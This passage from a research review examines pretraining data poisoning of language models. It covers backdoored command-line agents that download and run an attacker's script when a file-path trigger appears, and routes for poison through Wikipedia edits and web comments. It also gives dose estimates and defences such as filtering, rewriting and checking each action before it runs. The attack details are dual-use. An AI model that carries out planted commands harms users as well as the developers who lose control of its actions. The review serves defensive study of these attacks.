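The team also compared poison that imitated conversations, as in the 2024 study, with poison that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Prose worked much better. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts after prose poison, but on only 3.2% after conversation poison. With the rare-string trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose gives the model a belief it can act on in any format, while clean post-training easily overwrites an imitated reply. They did not test this explanation directly. The 2024 study used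 only conversations, so it may have underestimated what pretraining poison can do.

The results for prose poison are averages of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

| Prompts or replies with the planted command, after all post-training (%) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text: prompts, at least once in 32 tries | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) |
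| Ordinary text: single replies | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string: prompts, at least once in 32 tries | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) |
| Rare string: single replies | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |

Hu and colleagues counted 32 tries because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For the rare string, though, the successes cluster on certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, the share with at least one success would be

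$$1-(1-0.018)^{32}\approx 44\%$$

rather than 10.5%. On most prompts, then, more attempts would probably not help the attacker much.

The team searched the agents' output for the command instead of running it. A language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary-text trigger would have worked as written, compared with 93.7% of those produced with the rare string.

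Clean post-training did not weaken the strongest backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary-text trigger, the average rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after SFT, then changed little after DPO (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). SFT seems to have brought out the behaviour by teaching the models the chat format in which they could use it.

Average success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend is clearer for the ordinary-text trigger, where the worst run at 4 billion parameters beat the best at 1.7 billion. For the rare string, the ranges overlap at every size. Runs that differed only in random seed gave very different results, such as 24.4% and 83.5% for the same 1.7-billion-parameter setup. This variation is a reason for caution about the size comparisons in the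 2024 study, which seems to have used only one run per setting.

### Controls and smaller doses for the agents

Models pretrained without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it in response to a separate set of ordinary command-line requests. When the team removed the rare string from its test prompts, they produced it in at most 0.06% of replies. Poisoning didn't reduce the models' general ability. At 4 billion parameters, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for unpoisoned models.

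The controls are weaker for the ordinary-text trigger. Its test prompts were requests to set up software or machines, for which downloading and running a script is natural. Hu and colleagues excluded such requests when testing the rare string, in case the requests alone set off the command. They report no test of the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path. The agents responded at almost the same rate to paths from the poison and to new ones (92.2% and 92.0% after SFT), so they had not just memorized particular paths. But part of the 92.7% could be a response to the kind of request, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% doesn't measure the difference between the triggers alone.

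According to the abstract, the attack success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was about 92% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and stayed above zero at 0.0005%, but these figures are for different triggers. Hu and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates on the full 100 billion tokens mainly with the rare string, using one run per rate. With that trigger, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). At the lowest rate, it never succeeded without the trigger, which suggests that a trace of the backdoor survived, though an attacker could hardly rely on it.

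Other small-dose runs used less training text for the smaller models. All five runs with 250 poison documents, including one at 4 billion parameters with the ordinary-text trigger, ended with 0% success. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These results don't show vulnerability simply growing with model size, though each came from a single run and the poisoning rate differed between runs.

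Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their largest model is far smaller than commercial ones. They also left out the phase of training on high-quality text that many developers now add after pretraining, which might weaken the backdoor or leave it intact. Their reinforcement learning was brief and used tasks that take a single command, so longer training on realistic work might have a different effect. The planted command was always the same, so it is still unknown whether pretraining poison could teach an agent to adapt its commands to the machine it is on, or to add subtle flaws to the code it writes.

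## Whether poison can reach training data, how much is needed, and what defences follow

Zhang's poisoning study and the agent study that followed both began with poison already in the training data. An outside attacker would first have to publish text that a web crawler collects and the developer's filters keep.

### Routes into the training data

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could reach their main poisoning rate of 0.1% through Wikipedia alone. They start from an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the tokens in English Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic copies of the site, so an edit made just before the next copy can end up in the data even if other editors soon undo it. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, which gives

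$$0.065\times 0.043\approx 0.0028$$

or 0.28% of the data (the paper has 0.27%). To reach that share, the attacker would have to alter every passage within reach, and the developer's filters would have to let all of it through.

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, many of which have comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a poisoned comment would reach a training set. Its method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities that a page has comments, that a comment remains after text extraction, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

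They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced comments in the archived pages with poison, in the form of questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words together. Text extraction kept 71.9% of these comments. The filters behind Dolma 3, the corpus for a recent version of OLMo, then kept 5.5% of the pages. The result is

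$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13% of documents. The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the poison itself made little difference. These filters judge whole pages and do not look for suspicious passages.

Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so an attacker could reach more documents through comments than through Wikipedia. The comparison is loose, because the 0.13% estimate for comments is a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. The 3.4% also includes pages where people need an account to comment. In another count from the same crawl, only 23% of the pages with comments had a form open to anyone. If an attacker could use only those pages, and the filters treated them like the rest, the 0.13% would fall to about 0.03%.

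Zhang's poisoning rates are also shares of tokens, which are very different from shares of documents. If the average page had 750 words, a 37.5-word comment would be 5% of it, and poisoned comments on 0.13% of pages would supply less than 0.01% of the words. That is far below 0.1% but above the lowest rate at which Zhang's gibberish attack worked.

Some sites block automated comments in ways that an archived page doesn't show, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. HalfLife can also rule out a route. Advertisers, like commenters, can put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in archived pages. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

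### A percentage or a number of documents

Zhang and colleagues reported the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, but their experiment couldn't show whether the percentage or the absolute amount matters. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% always meant 1 million poison tokens. Separating the two requires changing the amount of clean text while keeping the amount of poison the same.

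Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a version of Zhang's gibberish attack on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and included 100, 250 or 500 poison documents in its data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Its effect was about equally strong across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

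Larger models saw more clean text in this experiment, so their faster learning might have offset the dilution of the poison. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered most. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

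Converting both studies' doses to tokens gives a rough comparison:

| Gibberish attack | Poison tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.0001% of 100 billion | 100,000 | No clear effect after post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | about 168,000 | Failed after pretraining |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | about 420,000 | Worked after pretraining |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% of 100 billion | 1 million | Worked after post-training |

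The totals are compatible, but the studies used different poison documents and measured success at different stages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors persist through realistic post-training. In a separate test, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor with 2,500 documents, and it produced their terminal command on only 1.4% of prompts.

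Graf and colleagues estimate an attacker's workload using the figure of 250 poisoned documents. At their inclusion rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a corpus would take about 190,000 attempts, which automated software could feasibly make. But Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. If the total number of poison tokens matters, matching Souly's total would take about 8,400 comments in the corpus and more than 6 million attempts. Neither study tested whether many short comments work as well as a few long documents.

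### General damage to a model

Poison may also make a model worse at ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$. They pretrained five sizes of model, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison that taught gibberish or a switch to French. They then compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text, $P_{\text{poisoned}}$, with that of a matching clean model:

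$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

A simple argument gives $a=2$. A little poison moves the model's parameters away from their best values by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss near a smooth minimum rises with the square of that distance. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

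Halder and colleagues propose that rare examples cause the difference, and they show how by solving a simplified regression model in which $q$ describes how quickly extreme values become rare. When clean data are scarce relative to the number of parameters, a single poison example can dominate what the model learns about a feature, and the exponent is $q/(q+2)$. Plentiful clean data dilute the poison, and the exponent becomes $2-2/q$. For $q=2$, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth in the first case and a hundredth in the second.

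Linking this regression to language models requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not established. Their experiments also used more poison than a realistic attacker would, and they caution that the law may not hold at very small poisoning rates. Because they measured damage on clean text rather than whether a trigger works, their results do not conflict with Souly's document count.

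### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

To see whether comments could change a model's opinions, Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They wrote 60 short exchanges for each of three pairs, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often a model gives the attacker's answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% of tokens, poisoned models scored higher than clean ones by these amounts:

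| Increase in score (percentage points) | 65M | 150M | 260M | 709M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 18.6 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| After clean SFT | 7.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Graf's larger models learned the preference about as well as the smaller ones but kept less of it after SFT. In Hu and colleagues' command-line agents, by contrast, backdoors grew stronger on average from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. The results conflict even more when the amount of poison is taken into account. Graf's larger models trained on more text, so at the same poisoning rate the largest saw about 20 times as many poison tokens as the smallest, whereas Hu's models all saw the same amount.

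The attackers' different goals may explain part of this. A general preference affects ordinary conversations, and SFT trains on those, so clean examples can change it. If a trigger never appears in the clean examples, SFT is unlikely to change the model's response to it. But Zhang's planted preferences also had no trigger, and they persisted through SFT and DPO in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

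The studies also differ in their poison documents and post-training data, and their model sizes barely overlap. Graf's scores after SFT are too close at the two largest sizes for the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points to mean much. A fairer test would be to plant a preference and a triggered command in the same models, then give them the same post-training.

### Feasibility and actual harm

None of these experiments traces poison from a live website into a commercial model. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments, and for their model tests they added poison directly to the training data. Souly and colleagues state that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". Hu and colleagues come closest to the final stage of an attack, with agents that output a working command after full post-training, but they also put the poison in the corpus themselves. These experiments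 show that the individual steps are feasible under different conditions, but they do not measure harm to users.

### Filtering and rewriting

Some kinds of poison are easier to filter than others. Zhang and colleagues expect that a perplexity filter could detect gibberish and a toxicity filter could detect some harmful answers. Their prompt-repeating and belief documents are ordinary English, so most filters would probably keep them. Filters also miss poison in sources they aren't applied to, and OLMo's developers did not apply their toxicity filter to Wikipedia.

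Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to find nearly all the poison. Zhang's test of different poison amounts supports this for the gibberish attack, which still worked when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. That is the amount that would remain if a filter removed 99% of the poison from a 0.1% attack. A less thorough filter could still help against harder attacks, since Hu's rare-string backdoor almost stopped working when the amount of poison fell by 90%.

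Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on all four of Zhang's attacks by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned pages one paragraph at a time. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages and repeated prompts in 1.0%. For the attack meant to undo safety training, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so rewriting usually broke the link between them. Planted beliefs survived in 65.3% of pages, because a good paraphrase preserves false claims too. Hu's prose documents might also survive, especially when the trigger is an ordinary file path, but Graf and colleagues did not test them.

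A developer might instead search the data for the planted behaviour. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail, because a poison can teach a model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response even though neither is in the training text. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a model on their data.

The method uses the gradient, the direction in which a piece of text changes the model's parameters during training. Bouaziz and colleagues search for a poison text $x$ whose gradient $g(x)$ points in nearly the same direction as the gradient $g_s$ for the secret pair:

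$$\text{similarity}(x)=\frac{g_s\cdot g(x)}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert}$$

The search maximises the similarity, which is 1 when the two directions are the same. Training on the poison therefore changes the model much as training on the secret would. To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each secret token is among the 20 tokens the model ranks most likely at that position. A random token would be in the top 20 about 0.04% of the time.

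When less than 0.005% of training tokens were poisoned, the match in a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a probability below $10^{-55}$ of arising by chance. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) kept this result in the conference version. Larger models were more sensitive to the poison.

The method would be hard for an attacker to use because it requires the target's tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and enough computing power to train a similar model first. The poison texts are jumbles of words, and a standard quality classifier marked every one as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues planted only random tokens and did not test the effect of post-training.

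### Checking sources, retraining and limiting actions

Because poison can look like normal text, Graf and colleagues suggest checking where text comes from. Developers could remove comments before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag new comments. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could protect many sites at once. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures, and removing comments would discard a lot of harmless text.

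Clean post-training can remove some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during SFT that made models answer harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 in all, was enough for a success rate above 90%. Clean reinforcement learning from human preferences then reduced that rate to nearly zero, and clean DPO did the same in models trained on fewer poisoned SFT examples.

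This training included many harmful requests with safe answers preferred, so it directly opposed the planted behaviour. That may be why it worked, whereas clean post-training failed to remove the gibberish in Zhang's study or the terminal command in Hu's. The protection depended on clean preference data. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the SFT refusals and up to 1% of the DPO pairs, the attack succeeded almost every time.

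Developers can also train specifically against backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a method for this, but it targets poison in instruction tuning, a form of SFT.

For agents, Hu and colleagues favour checking each action before it runs. A developer can limit an agent's permissions, run its commands in an isolated environment, or ask a person to approve risky ones. These measures do not depend on finding the poison or the trigger. This helps when the trigger is an ordinary file path, because removing such paths from the input would make the agent less useful. A check still has to distinguish an attacker's download from a legitimate one, since many real installation guides include a step that downloads and runs a script. Checking actions would help less against a backdoor that adds subtle flaws to code.

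### Harmless test backdoors

Zhang and colleagues want developers to plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs at several poisoning rates. The idea had already appeared in Google's report on PaLM 2 and a later survey of alignment research. A developer could pair a meaningless trigger with a harmless fixed reply, so the test would not reduce the model's general ability. Because the developer would know the trigger, it could measure exactly how often the backdoor survives and whether detection tools find it.

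Such tests would avoid the limits of small models and short training. If developers planted the same number of documents in runs of different lengths, the tests could also help settle whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters. A fixed reply is probably easier to plant than a harmful action that depends on the situation, so a surviving test backdoor would not prove that the harder attack works. If a test backdoor disappeared, a more persistent one might still survive the same training.
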